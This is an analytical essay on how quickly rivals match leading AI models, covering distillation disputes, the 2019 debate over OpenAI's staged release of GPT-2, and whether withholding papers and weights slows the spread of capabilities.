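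GPT-3 kept its lead for much longer. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3's publication, Cottier was 90% confident that no freely downloadable model was uncontroversially better. Cottier's judgment and Raschka's index are different measures, but the difference between two and a half years and two to six months is too large to come from that alone.

The lags measure only how long it takes to match a score, so shorter lags do not mean that developers have become better at replication. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, but nobody outside Anthropic knows enough about Fable's recipe to attempt a copy. Releasing a model's weights doesn't reveal its recipe either. Of the 16 notable open releases that Mozilla checked, none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

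### Distillation as a shortcut

A new model could catch up this quickly in part by training on the original's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers later wrote in *Nature* that they had not deliberately used OpenAI's outputs, but that web pages in their training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. If so, developers who train on recent web pages do some distillation by accident.

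In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic based the accusation on its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

At 1,000 tokens each, sixteen million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens, less than 1% of what DeepSeek used to pretrain its 67-billion-parameter model in 2023. Distillation on this scale cannot replace pretraining, but it can teach a model that already has broad knowledge how to reason through problems or use software, as Huang and colleagues showed with their cheap copy of o1.

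The small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers also show clearly that training on another model's answers works. It is uncertain how much this method has helped competitors catch up with any proprietary model, because those competitors also have large training budgets and skilled researchers.

A developer who wants to prevent distillation has to weigh protection against usefulness, because every customer who receives useful answers could train on them. Hiding the model's reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, makes the answers less informative but also harder for customers to check.

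### The dispute over GPT-2

The argument over whether withholding a model does any good began with GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to produce spam and fake news, so in February 2019 it released only the smallest of four versions. It released the next two in May and August and the largest in November, along with samples of the models' writing to help others build detectors.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, describes academics who study language processing as reacting largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2. Some said the model was nothing special and OpenAI had withheld it only for publicity. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accepts that misuse is a real concern but argues that suppressing access suits only some dangerous technologies,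 and that for GPT-2 it was unnecessary and bad for research. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* replies that access to AI is not good in itself and matters more as the technology becomes more powerful.

Two groups of students then also had to decide whether to release their own copies. Connor Leahy announced a replica on June 6, 2019, and decided a week later not to release it. Leahy knew by then that it was much worse than GPT-2, but argued in the *Addendum* that somebody could still use it as a "shortcut" to a stronger model. Leahy's main argument was that researchers needed accepted habits of caution before anyone built something truly dangerous, and the quality of the copy made little difference to it.

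The Brown team published its model later that summer. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy. They reasoned that if two master's students with no experience in language modeling could do it, many others could too, so withholding the weights protected nobody.

That argument is incomplete because one capable group's success does not show that everyone can copy a model. The students had free compute from Google worth about $50,000 at market prices, which most people who wanted to produce spam did not have. Leahy also had free compute and still failed. Publishing the copy gives the model to people who could not have made it themselves.

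The replicas did not change OpenAI's schedule much. By November 2019, other groups had released larger language models. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* says the company kept to its plan anyway, to give the field a full example of a staged release. By then, the staged release served more as practice for later models than as a way to contain GPT-2.

Five years later, Jack Clark, who had worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI, argued in an essay quoted by Willison that AI researchers often foresee real risks but have a poor record of predicting when they will arrive and how severe they will be. This supports the critics' view that OpenAI acted too early, but not the stronger claim that withholding a model can never help.

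### Who the delay affects

Withholding papers and model weights seems to slow the spread of capabilities. According to Cottier, OpenAI could have published its GPT-3 paper about four months earlier than it did, and DeepMind could have published its Gopher paper about nine months earlier. Both developers delayed partly to postpone wide access, and Cottier thinks both delays significantly slowed the spread of similar models. OpenAI also kept GPT-3's weights private, and two years passed before researchers could get a comparable model.

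The delay gained by withholding a model is useful only if somebody uses it, for example to build detectors for machine-written text or to learn how people misuse the model through a monitored API. The delay is also longer for some groups than for others. DeepMind needed seven months to surpass GPT-3, while university researchers waited 23 months for Meta's copy. Withholding GPT-3 therefore slowed the people who wanted to examine the technology more than it slowed the groups most able to advance it.

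This is the best argument for the view that secrecy mainly shuts out scrutiny. But spammers and small criminal groups have no more compute than universities do, so secrecy delays them too. Keeping weights private does little for a developer worried about a race between large companies, but much more for one worried about misuse by people with little money, at least until somebody else publishes.

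Partial access can separate the two groups. Meta gave OPT-175B to researchers who applied for it, and OpenAI let outsiders query GPT-3 without giving them the weights. But queries are not enough for research on a model's internal workings, and restricted weights can quickly become public, as LLaMA's did when they leaked.

### Publicity and technical detail

Even when a developer withholds a model's weights, others can learn that the model works. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3 as the factor that most sped up the development of similar models, ahead of donated compute and open-source training tools. Other leading developers already had the engineers, text and processors, but they were not convinced that making a language model much larger would be worth the money.

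DeepMind and Google make a useful comparison because both had ample resources and could read the same papers. DeepMind was already scaling up its models when GPT-3 appeared, and it surpassed GPT-3 in seven months. Google had paid less attention to scaling and took an estimated 18 months to do the same with its PaLM model. Two companies are not much evidence, but access to technical detail does not easily explain the difference.

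Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 sped up both companies by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. This rests partly on an estimate that GPT-3 arrived 11 months earlier than experts would have expected. That figure is a weighted average of three very different ones:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

The first two estimates come from the average trend in training compute. That trend would have reached GPT-3's level 25 months after the paper appeared, and a tenth of that level after 2 months. Cottier also used the lower level because models with about ten times the compute of the trend were common. The 12-month estimate comes from a remark by one researcher. Weighting the three estimates differently could give almost any answer between 2 and 25 months, so the claim that publicity mattered is better supported than any estimate of how much it mattered.

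It is also unclear which kind of publicity encouraged competitors most. Excitement about GPT-3 grew most after people began posting examples from the API on Twitter, weeks after the paper came out. OpenAI had chosen the API partly as a safer alternative to releasing the weights, but the demonstrations may have encouraged competitors more than the paper did.

A developer who wants to slow its rivals would therefore have to hide a model's existence and results, as DeepMind did with Gopher for a year. But outsiders cannot examine or prepare for a model they have never heard of. Secrecy would also probably slow rivals less today than in 2020, when it was surprising that scaling worked at all. Every large developer has since acted on that finding.
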